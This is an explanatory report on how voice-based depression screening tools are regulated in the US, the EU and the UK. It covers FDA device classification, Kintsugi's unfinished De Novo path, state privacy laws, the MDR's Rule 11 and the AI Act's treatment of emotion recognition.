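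Finding people with depression does not guarantee that they get treatment. In the postpartum app study, nurses made 475 calls to 317 women who had screened positive, asked for contact or stopped responding to the app. Of those women, 254 preferred to continue monitoring in the app rather than seek care at a clinic.

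## United States: when a voice tool is a medical device, and the routes to authorisation

The FDA checks software only if it counts as a medical device, and that depends mostly on what the maker says the software is for. A doctor may therefore see a voice score during a consultation from software that the FDA hasn't checked.

### How a claim makes software a device

Federal law defines a device as, among other things, a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Regulators call this purpose the intended use. When the FDA decides whether a product is only for wellness, it considers the labelling, the advertising, the user interface and what the software does. A "not for diagnosis" disclaimer would therefore not make a tool a wellness product if its screen tells users they have depression.

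US law would treat Kintsugi's DAM model differently depending on how a company sold it, even if the model and its error rates stayed the same. The company could offer it as a phone app that "tracks your mood", as a telehealth tool that uses the score to "flag possible depression for a clinician", or as software that "diagnoses depression".

| Claim | Likely status under the 2026 guidance | Main reason |
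|---|---|---|
| "Tracks your mood" | Left alone, if nothing in the product refers to depression | The FDA's wellness policy |
| "Flags possible depression for a clinician" | Device that needs authorisation | It analyses a signal and names a condition |
| "Diagnoses depression" | Device that needs authorisation and stronger evidence | Diagnosis is in the legal definition of a device |

The FDA has not published a ruling on any of these claims for a voice tool. The table is based on the FDA's general guidance, which is not legally binding but shows how its staff interpret the law.

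### "Tracks your mood"

Under *General Wellness* (2026), a policy reissued on 6 January, the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that make only general claims about matters such as stress, relaxation, sleep or mental acuity. Mood is not on the list, but it is close to stress management. A phone that records a voice also counts as low-risk, because it does not pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use something hazardous such as a laser. These criteria do not cover the effects of a wrong score on the user.

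The 2026 policy is more lenient towards products with sensors. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, because it considered estimating blood pressure inherently tied to diagnosing disease. The new policy allows such estimates if the company has validated them and sells them only for wellness. In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the law firm Covington calls this a shift from excluding certain biomarkers to analysing claims. A voice app can probably measure pitch and pauses and report "stress", as long as it makes no claims about illness.

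A product can easily fall outside the policy, since it only has to name a disease, show a diagnostic threshold or claim to be "clinical grade" in its labelling, advertising or interface. Cigna used that last phrase for the stress test that gave Yawer and colleagues' volunteers unrelated scores ten minutes apart. An app that plotted an estimated PHQ-9 total with a line at 10 would also fall outside the policy, because 10 is a threshold for depression.

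The app may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a condition, describe the result as abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage an illness. "Your recordings differ from your usual range" would probably be acceptable, but "Signs of Depression Detected", the wording of Kintsugi's earlier tool, would not. Although the rule keeps unchecked software from telling people they are ill, it encourages vague wording. A user with serious depression gets a hint about "mental fitness", and the company need not show that the hint is right. The FDA notes that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

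### "Flags possible depression for a clinician"

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software for health professionals from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions software must meet to qualify.

| Condition for the exemption | A voice tool that flags depression |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body | Fails, because it analyses recorded sound |
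| Works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Fails, because raw audio is not information of this kind |
| Supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnostic output | Probably fails, because it names one condition |
| Lets the professional check the basis for the recommendation | Probably fails, because nobody can check a neural network's reasoning from its score |

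The exemption is meant for software that works with facts a doctor could check, so it excludes software that analyses signals. If a program suggests a drug because a guideline recommends it for the patient's diagnosis, the doctor can read the guideline. But when DAM turns a recording into 1,536 numbers and then into a score of −0.4, the doctor cannot tell whether it measured the voice correctly. Software that takes its own measurements therefore remains a device, even when a professional makes the final decision.

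The FDA classes software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences, in order to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection, as a device. In the FDA's analysis, the software fails the criteria on signal, type of information and specific output. The same reasoning would apply to depression, even if a developer objected that a microphone is not a medical instrument and that a single 25-second recording is not a pattern. The FDA does draw a similar distinction for other measurements, treating one blood pressure reading as medical information but hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern.

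Softer wording does not stop software from counting as a device either. In another example, the FDA counts software as a device when it uses five successive heartbeat intervals to identify a *possible* irregular rhythm and recommend follow-up testing.

The January revision relaxed one condition. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this perhaps the most significant change, "but also a bit confusing". The change doesn't help voice tools, because the software must still meet every other condition. At a March town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said that a program that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can benefit from the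 change, but one that reaches a definitive diagnosis from waveforms or other signals cannot.

The exemption therefore favours tools that analyse words over tools that analyse sound, regardless of which are more accurate. A program that read the symptoms in a patient's record and listed depression among several explanations might be exempt if it showed its reasoning. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks depression treatments using a patient's record. This software is a device only because it does not show the doctor the full studies or identify those that best match the patient, and the maker could correct both faults. Similar changes would not make an acoustic tool exempt. A program that transcribes a consultation and analyses the transcript falls between these cases, and its status would depend on how much weight the FDA gave to the original recording.

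The exemption covers only software for health professionals. An app that tells users directly that they may be depressed is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software aimed at patients.

### "Diagnoses depression"

A company that claims its tool diagnoses depression is not eligible for an exemption from medical device regulation. It also has to prove more, because a diagnosis requires ruling out other causes as well as recognising the symptoms.

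On 6 November 2025, FDA advisers considered a related case, an over-the-counter generative AI product that would both diagnose and treat major depression with no clinician involved. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they concluded that current AI cannot reliably rule out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They wanted close agreement with clinicians, extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the product to stop or pass the user to a person when it was uncertain. Their advice concerned chatbots, but a tool that only scores the sound of a voice would be even less able to make these judgements because it cannot ask about thyroid disease or suicidal thoughts.

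The FDA has authorised diagnostic products in neighbouring fields only as aids to clinicians, who make the diagnosis.

### 510(k), De Novo and special controls

The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that about 97% of AI devices have taken this route.

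A voice tool for depression would have no predicate. The authorised autism aids could not serve as one, because a predicate must have the same intended use, and they help diagnose autism in small children rather than detect depression in adults. The maker would have to file a De Novo request, the route for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants the request, it writes a regulation for the new type, including special controls, requirements that every later product of that type must meet. Competitors can then file 510(k)s with the first product as their predicate, so the first company bears most of the cost of settling the rules. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and needs premarket approval, the most demanding route.

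The precedents come from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism. In 2013 the FDA granted a De Novo request for NEBA, which measures electrical activity in the brain to help assess ADHD in people aged 6 to 17. Its maker had tested it on 275 children and adolescents with attention or behaviour problems, and the FDA authorised it for use only alongside a full clinical evaluation. In 2021 the agency did the same for Cognoa's autism diagnosis aid, now called Canvas Dx, which combines a caregiver's answers, a health professional's answers and specialists' analysis of home videos.

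The special controls for Cognoa's device are the best available guide to the requirements a voice tool would face. The maker must test clinical performance against a reference method of diagnosis and report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values. It must also describe the algorithm in detail, verify the software, and show that the intended users can operate the device correctly. The labelling must summarise the tests and explain how to interpret each output.

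In the study behind Cognoa's request, specialists diagnosed 425 children aged 18 months to 5 years. The software gave a definite answer for only 32% of them, about 135 children. Among those, it was right for 98.4% of the autistic children and 78.9% of the others. The FDA authorised the device even though it gave no answer for about two-thirds of the children, so Kintsugi's indeterminate rate of 35% was not disqualifying in itself. But the definite answers have to be accurate. Among people who got an answer, Cognoa's software missed fewer than 2% of the autistic children, whereas Kintsugi's earlier model missed 29% of those with high PHQ-9 totals.

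Adam Moen, who writes evidence pages for a mental health app, reports in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) that the FDA's list of AI devices now includes six autism aids. Some may be new versions of one product, but the number suggests that later products benefit once a De Novo grant has created a category.

Authorisation does not show that patients end up better off. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

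### No authorised voice tool for depression

As of early December 2026, no voice-based tool for detecting depression appears to have FDA authorisation, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Jay Gupta described existing diagnostic devices for mental health to the November 2025 committee, his examples were the ADHD and autism aids. Kintsugi, which had made the most publicly known progress, planned a De Novo request because no equivalent product existed, but it closed without obtaining authorisation.

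Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's AI list on 29 September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among its 1,614 entries, which were current to 4 September. This does not rule out an authorised voice tool, because most voice tools are not generative and the FDA does not present the list as complete. But a De Novo grant for a depression detector would have created a new device category, and the company would have had strong reason to advertise it.

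The FDA has authorised software to treat depression, but no voice tool to help detect it. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with major depression who are already taking an antidepressant. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, listed prescription products for conditions such as substance use disorder under an existing regulation for computerised behavioural therapy.

### Kintsugi's four years with the FDA

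Kintsugi's slides for the November 2025 meeting list four one-hour meetings with the agency. These were pre-submission meetings, in which a company gets feedback on its plans before it applies.

| Year | What Kintsugi and the FDA discussed |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route, and what should count as the true diagnosis |
| 2023 | The wording of the intended use, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study |
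| 2024 | The lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan and how experts would settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | How to design studies of clinical utility, precision and ease of use |

Kintsugi announced that it was closing its commercial business and would publish its models. AI Directory's *Kintsugi shuts down opens depression detection voice AI public domain* dates the announcement to 11 February 2026.

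Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever made its De Novo request. Its slides refer to a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests it had already filed, but the FDA's summary of the same testimony describes the submission as "upcoming". In its closing statement, the company wrote that it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" but also that "we may not have reached the finish line ourselves". Innolitics says the company never filed. Robert Hart reports in The Verge that it ran out of money while waiting for its final submission (*It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, 2026).

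Kintsugi almost certainly never filed a complete De Novo request, so the FDA never refused one. The FDA's wording is the strongest evidence, because the agency would know whether it had received a request. In addition, at the 2025 meeting the company was still discussing how to design three studies that its application would have relied on. The "failure to win clearance" in some accounts therefore means that the company did not get as far as applying.

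The process used up much of the $28 million to $30 million that Kintsugi had raised. According to Nico in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, the company's founder, Grace Chang, put the cost at more than $16 million, with another $1 million to $4 million needed to finish. Hart reports that Chang turned down short-term offers she considered predatory, including one of about $50,000 a week for $1 million in equity.

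### Chang's criticism of the process

Chang told Hart that her team had spent a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI. She also complained that the rules suit products with fixed designs, such as hip implants, and can force a company to freeze a model it would otherwise keep improving. Government shutdowns caused further delays. She argued that the pursuit of perfection should not delay progress. In her slides for the advisers, she asked for shorter feedback cycles and earlier coordination with Medicare, which can take years to pay for a device after the FDA authorises it.

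Some of this is fair. A start-up pays its engineers every month whether or not the regulator is ready, and the shutdown of October and November 2025 alone lasted six weeks. An hour of discussion a year seems very little for a new kind of product. But the meetings were a year apart partly because Kintsugi had to run pilot studies and design a pivotal trial in between. The FDA normally aims to answer a pre-submission within about 70 days.

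Companies can now file a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance how they will update a model and test each update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new application, which weakens the complaint that authorisation freezes models. A plan would cover routine retraining, but it would not cover some improvements, such as a new use or a new group of patients.

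At the same meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the research centre NCHR argued that the FDA should require randomised controlled trials for new mental health devices, whichever route to authorisation they took. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the agency for clearing digital devices on limited evidence and dealing with problems afterwards. They were mainly discussing therapy software, which can do more direct harm than a screening score, but their objection also applies to Kintsugi's central argument. Kintsugi argues that fewer than 4% of primary care visits include mental health screening, so even an imperfect tool would be a large improvement. That improvement depends on what happens to the people flagged, and Kintsugi had only just reached the question of clinical utility in its 2025 meeting.

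Innolitics, which sells advice on FDA applications and so has a commercial interest, blames neither side alone. It proposes that companies submit less evidence before authorisation and commit to collecting much more afterwards. It also points out that authorisation has not saved other firms. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised products but took in $12.7 million against expenses of $136 million, and went bankrupt in 2023. Insurers had seen too little evidence from ordinary care to pay for its products. Kintsugi would probably have had the same problem a year or two later.

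### The open release and the risk of misuse

Nicholas Cummins, who lectures on speech analysis and responsible AI at King's College London, doubts that another company could simply take Kintsugi's model through the FDA. He told Hart that open releases often lack the "paper trail" regulators expect, which records how developers trained and validated a model and tested its safety. He expects companies to use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation. Even then, he warned, a voice tool would have a "reasonable" risk of errors because depression appears differently across people, languages and cultures.

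Kintsugi's published material supports him. The company withheld the audio, so a new owner could not rerun the original tests. Even with the audio, a new owner would need its own clinical study.

The release also lets anyone run the model outside a clinic. Hart suggests that employers or insurers could use it to look for signs of depression without the safeguards of health care. Chang replied that the organisations with most to gain from abusing it also "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it", and that underuse is the more realistic risk.

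Her argument holds better for some organisations than for others. Federal disability law bars employers from requiring medical examinations before they make a job offer and restricts them afterwards, and health insurers generally cannot charge individuals more because of their medical history. Life insurers can take health into account in most states. Such barriers also deter only organisations that expect someone to notice. A company that already records its calls could run DAM on them without telling anyone, and callers would have no reason to suspect it.

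The model's errors would add to the harm. As in a clinic, most of the people it flagged would not be depressed, so an employer who screened staff with it would mostly penalise healthy people for how they sound.

### Voice scores in drug trials

Drug companies that want to measure patients' speech in a trial have a separate route, in which the FDA assesses whether the measure gives trustworthy evidence about the drug. A sponsor can justify a measure within one drug's application, or the tool's developer can ask the FDA to "qualify" it. Any sponsor can then use the qualified tool for the stated purpose without justifying it again.

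The FDA started the ISTAND programme (Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs) in 2020 for tools that did not fit its existing qualification schemes. A developer submits a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full package of evidence. In January 2024 the FDA accepted a letter of intent from the American company Deliberate AI, whose software became the first AI-based tool in the programme. The software estimates the severity of depression and anxiety from several kinds of behavioural signal, not only acoustic ones.

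Acceptance means the FDA thinks the proposal is worth developing, not that the score is valid. The tool does not appear to have completed the later stages, and a sponsor cannot treat it as qualified until it does. The hardest part will probably be deciding what to compare the score with, because clinicians' ratings also contain errors.

### Products on sale without authorisation

Innolitics lists three ways companies avoid FDA review: claiming the decision-support exemption, selling a product for general wellness, and adding a disclaimer that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It calls all three "cop-outs" and says they are legal, "some more than others". There are examples of the first two among voice tools on the American market.

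Sonde Health took the wellness approach. *New Study Shows Promise for Voice-Based Mental Health Monitoring* (Pennic, 2024) reports that by March 2024 its "Mental Fitness" score was part of consumer health apps, life insurers' health apps, audio wearables and cars. The score's labels, "Excellent", "Good" and "Pay attention", name no disease, which fits the FDA's policy. The company's research, however, compares the scores with symptoms of depression, and nearly 40% of participants in its four-week study reported changing their behaviour or lifestyle because of the app. Advertising the score as a sign of depression could turn the wellness product into a medical device, though publishing a study does not.

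Kintsugi's software was in use before any authorisation. Citeline's *Kintsugi's AI Software Analyzes Voice For Signs Of Depression, Anxiety* described companies evaluating it in call centres, telehealth services and remote monitoring apps. By November 2025 the company's slides featured Dreavita, a behavioural health platform where clinicians described the tool as a "sixth sense". The slides also presented the software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". This makes it easy to use, but patients may not know they are being assessed.

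Canary Speech (2026) uses the language of decision support to describe a product that screens adults for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. The description is in a model card dated 27 January 2026, in the registry of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. A clinician records at least 40 seconds of conversation and gets a result 10 to 15 seconds later. The card lists the product as in production and available in the United States. The company instructs clinicians to obtain the patient's informed consent and makes them responsible for the diagnosis.

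Under "Regulatory Approval", the card lists compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and three certifications for information security and AI management. None of these is an FDA authorisation, and none concerns whether the tool detects depression. The health department also does not certify HIPAA compliance.

Canary Speech's product analyses the sound of speech for signs of a named disorder. In the FDA's cough example, software of that kind counted as a device, even though no clinician using it relied on it alone. The company may have a legal argument that the card does not set out, and the guidance does not bind the company or the courts. But keeping a clinician in charge of the diagnosis is not enough for the exemption, because the software must also not analyse a signal. A clinic that buys such a tool should ask the company for its reasoning in writing.

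### State laws

State laws apply whether or not the FDA has authorised a tool. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) linked the agency's interest in mental health to growing attention in the states, including Illinois.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It affects voice tools, although news reports mostly described it as a ban on AI therapists. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with safeguards, for supporting tasks such as keeping notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients as a therapist would, or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the last clause stops a psychologist or clinical social worker from using a voice score for depression in therapy, however accurate it is. The state can impose fines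 of up to $10,000 per violation.

The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a family doctor who screened patients by voice would probably not break this clause. Oddly, the clause bars voice screening by the professionals best placed to follow up a score with a long conversation.

Illinois also has the country's strictest biometric privacy law, passed in 2008. A private company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The law exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so clinics are much better protected from such suits than wellness apps or call centres.

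Whether a depression tool collects a voiceprint depends on its design. Kintsugi's earlier model used one. DAM does not, and its makers could argue that it measures mood, not identity. But Yeh and colleagues found that general speech networks retain a great deal of information about who is speaking. A court would have to decide whether the law depends on what could be learned from the numbers or on how the company uses them.

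Texas also protects voiceprints, but only its attorney general can sue. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, which probably includes a depression score. It requires consent, lets consumers sue, and applies to wellness apps that fall outside HIPAA. California requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. A caller who agrees to a recording "for quality purposes" may not have agreed to a test for depression. Under the Washington law, a company would need separate consent for that use unless the caller had asked for a service that required it.

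## Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries

In the European Union, as in the United States, a voice tool is a medical device if its maker says it has a medical purpose. European law is stricter because it has no exemption for software that only supports a professional's decision, and it covers products with a medical purpose even if they are unlikely to hurt anyone.

The main EU law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It covers software meant to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease, and the maker's label, instructions and advertising help to establish that purpose. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) of member state representatives, explains how the law applies to software. The current revision dates from 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update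 MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Companies may dispute the guidance, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law.

Under the guidance, software with a medical purpose is a device if it does more than store, send or look up data, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. A program that turns one person's recording into a depression score clearly qualifies. An app that showed people how fast they talk, without drawing conclusions about their health, would probably fall outside the rules, as fitness apps do. MDCG's May 2025 draft of the revision gives software that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recording system as an example of a medical device. Software that adds depression detection to call recording would presumably be one too.

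### How Rule 11 sets the class

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

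The MDCG provides an illustrative table, adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. The table combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how much the decision depends on the software.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
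| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Depression counts as serious. In one of MDCG's examples, diagnostic software that scores depression from information entered about symptoms such as mood and anxiety belongs in class IIb. The Estonian medicines agency's translation of the final revision (Ravimiamet, 2025) gives the same class.

A voice tool that indicates to a doctor that a patient probably has depression would almost certainly be in class IIb too. Under Rule 11, the class depends on the decision the software informs, which is the same whether the input is a recording or, as in the example, symptoms that someone enters.

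If a tool only suggested that a nurse give the patient a PHQ-9, its maker could argue that it informs clinical management and belongs in the lower class IIa. MDCG puts therapy software that adapts its own treatment of depression to its own diagnostic findings in the higher class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems. That rule would apply to an app that used voice scores to change a patient's therapy exercises automatically.

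Read literally, Rule 11 could also put an ordinary depression detector in class III, because a patient whose depression goes unnoticed may die by suicide. MDCG avoids this result by asking whether a wrong decision is reasonably likely to cause such harm. MDCG's reading is sensible for a tool that scores general severity, but it would be much harder to defend for one intended to assess suicide risk.

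### What a notified body checks

The makers of most class I devices certify their own products. Devices in class IIa and above must first be approved by a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and updating the product and for handling complaints. It also reviews technical documentation, including the maker's evaluation of the clinical evidence, and returns for regular audits. It normally relies on the maker's results rather than running the software on new patients.

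MDCG's *Guidance on Classification of Medical Devices* (2021) explains that every device needs a clinical evaluation, but that a clinical investigation before sale is compulsory only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions. The maker of a class IIb voice tool could therefore submit a test on existing recordings instead of a new clinical study. The notified body would have to decide whether that test was good enough for the claim.

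According to MDCG's software guidance, a manufacturer may not make a medical claim for software or put a CE mark on it unless clinical evidence supports the claim. The PHQ-9 comparisons in most of the large voice studies would support a claim to estimate a questionnaire result, but not a claim to detect major depression.

The CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets the EU's legal requirements, not proof that it benefits patients. The MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a test can satisfy it by giving accurate results, without evidence that patients recover sooner. Such results may not improve recovery, as in the German trial where feedback on PHQ-9 scores did not reduce the severity of depression.

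A CE mark may not even mean that a notified body has reviewed the software. Under transitional rules, some software that its maker placed in class I under the EU's older directives can stay on sale until the end of 2028, even though Rule 11 would now put it in a higher class. A clinic can check for a four-digit number beside the CE mark, which identifies the notified body and is absent from self-certified devices.

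Rule 11 may change. The European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. The existing rule applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a new text.

### When the AI Act makes a tool high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A class IIa or IIb voice tool would therefore be high-risk, while a self-certified class I device would not be, at least under this rule.

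According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Device law already requires some of these. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that makers must still comply with both laws, although it expects the AI requirements to move into device law eventually.

In late July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for stand-alone systems now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the delays do not cover most of the Act's transparency duties.

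| Date | What applies to voice tools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |

The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament. This probably won't help the maker of a depression tool, because the tool is the whole device, not a component of another one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could be useful because a maker needs data on ethnicity, for example, to find out whether its tool misses more depressed people in one group than in another.

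### Whether depression counts as an emotion

The AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Measurements of the voice count as biometric data. Which uses are legal depends on whether depression counts as an emotion, which the Act doesn't say.

There are good arguments that depression detection counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act. Depressed mood is one of the two core symptoms of depression in the DSM, and sadness is listed as an emotion in the Act's preamble. According to the preamble, lawmakers distrusted emotion recognition systems because of their limited reliability and because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. Those concerns apply just as much to depression scores. The technology also overlaps. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues, a model trained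 on emotional speech detected depression better than models trained on depression interviews.

The opposing argument is that depression is a lasting disorder, and a person can have it without feeling sad during a recording, or at all if the main symptom is loss of interest. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion, and a maker could argue that slow speech and long pauses are signs of a similar state. The maker may also have trained its model only on questionnaire totals, not on labels such as "sad" or "angry".

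The European Commission has in effect sided with the broader reading for workplaces and schools. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), and that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education would remain prohibited. This example makes sense only if the Commission thinks detecting depression involves inferring emotions, because otherwise the system would need no exception.

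The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they do not settle whether a company doctor may use a CE-marked voice tool when an employee asks for help. The Act's text allows emotion recognition for medical reasons, and the employee is a patient like any other. But the tool would be detecting depression at a workplace, which the Commission's example appears to forbid. A court might well distinguish an individual consultation from an employer's programme to monitor staff, since employees are in a weak position to refuse monitoring. Until a court does so, a company that relies on the medical exception risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

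The ban applies only in workplaces and schools, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses, but the definition still matters elsewhere.

| Use of a voice score | If depression counts as an emotion | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor uses a class IIb device | High-risk, and the patient must be told | High-risk as a medical device |
| Wellness app reports low mood and is not a device | High-risk, and the user must be told | Few duties under the AI Act |
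| Employer screens its staff | Banned unless the medical exception applies | Not banned by this rule, but high-risk if it affects decisions about staff |
| Call centre scores its customers | High-risk, and customers must be told | Few duties under the AI Act |

If a tool used in a clinic counts as emotion recognition, the main effect may be that its maker has to meet the high-risk duties in December 2027 instead of August 2028. The wellness app would be affected most, because it would go from almost no regulation under the Act to some of the heaviest.

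According to the law firm CMS, the European Commission gives examples in which a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions but may track its customers'. Because a recorded call contains both voices, software that separates the speakers badly could score the agent as well as the caller. A company would have to prevent this before using a depression tool on its calls.

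CMS also lists AI that infers emotions from written text among the systems outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. Like the American exemption for decision support, the ban treats text more leniently than sound. It would stop an employer from scoring employees' voices in a staff meeting, but not from running a depression model on their emails. Data protection law would still be a serious obstacle, since inferences about mental health are sensitive data.

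### The United Kingdom's two tests

Great Britain still uses rules based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, while Northern Ireland applies the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance for both in February 2025 and last revised it in July 2026. Under the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and "sufficient functionality".

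A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as screening, scoring or monitoring, and is aimed at symptoms that could be diagnosable or clinically relevant. A claim to track "low mood" is enough if the maker implies that users could include people with depression. The MHRA infers this from advertising, use or recommendation within the National Health Service (NHS), or an app that includes the PHQ-9 and lets people continue regardless of their score. In one MHRA example, a maker's website presents a product as a wellbeing aid, but its social media posts promote the product as a way to reduce the risk of depression. The maker must either comply with medical device regulations or remove such suggestions everywhere.

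This test is stricter than the American wellness policy. A "mental fitness" score could avoid it by keeping strictly to wellbeing claims, but the company could not then cite the score's correlation with the PHQ-9 to attract customers or encourage clinics to recommend the app to depressed patients.

The MHRA judges functionality by whether users can check the result themselves. A digital PHQ-9 that shows every answer, the points for each and the total can count as low functionality if user studies show that typical users reliably spot a wrong total without a calculator. It then isn't a medical device, even though doctors use it to screen for depression. The MHRA classes anything that processes data with AI as high functionality. Voice models use AI, so a voice tool with a medical purpose is a medical device.

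The most relevant of the MHRA's examples is software that monitors phone use and raises an alarm when a digital biomarker crosses a threshold that suggests a risk of relapse. Another is software that records and transcribes a consultation, then suggests diagnoses without reasoning the clinician can trace. The MHRA classes both as high functionality. Because the second analyses a transcript, a transcript-based depression tool would be treated no more leniently in Britain than an acoustic one.

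### Class I or class IIa in Britain

In Great Britain, the older rules put diagnostic software in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and otherwise usually in class I. The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" broadly, to include software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis or that its maker claims can do part of a clinician's diagnostic work. For products used by the public, even an indication of a diagnosis may be enough. Software that reports the probability of a mental health condition should be in class IIa if clinicians rely on the result to decide what to do next.

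To qualify for class I, which requires no outside review, a maker has to show that clinicians don't rely on the output in this way. It must gather evidence before selling the product and monitor how people use it afterward. The MHRA suggests built-in safeguards, such as requiring the clinician to record what other information was decisive and flagging cases where the clinician overruled the software.

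The more useful a voice score is to clinicians, the harder it is to keep in class I, but a company that proves nobody relies on its score also weakens the case for buying it. Busy clinicians may start to rely on a score that the maker described as background information. The monitoring requirement is meant to catch this, but makers of class I products do the monitoring themselves.

The lighter British rules are of little use to a company that sells a phone app. Many app stores have a single category for the United Kingdom, and the MHRA warns that a device sold through them must comply with the rules in both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The app would then need to satisfy the MDR, which applies in Northern Ireland and puts almost all mental health software that counts as a device in class IIa or higher. The British class matters more for software sold directly to hospitals or clinics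 in England, Scotland and Wales.

### Planned British reforms and NICE

British and EU rules may soon become more alike. On 8 May 2026, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations for devices entering the market in Great Britain. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes them as closely aligned with the MDR and the IMDRF framework. According to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, the regulations were proposed to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, with a three-year transition for general devices. The MHRA says in its mental health guidance that the legal text for classifying software is still in development, so the future class of a depression aid is not settled. If Britain adopts the IMDRF approach as the MDCG has, software that diagnoses depression would move up to class IIb, and many products now in class I would need outside approval.

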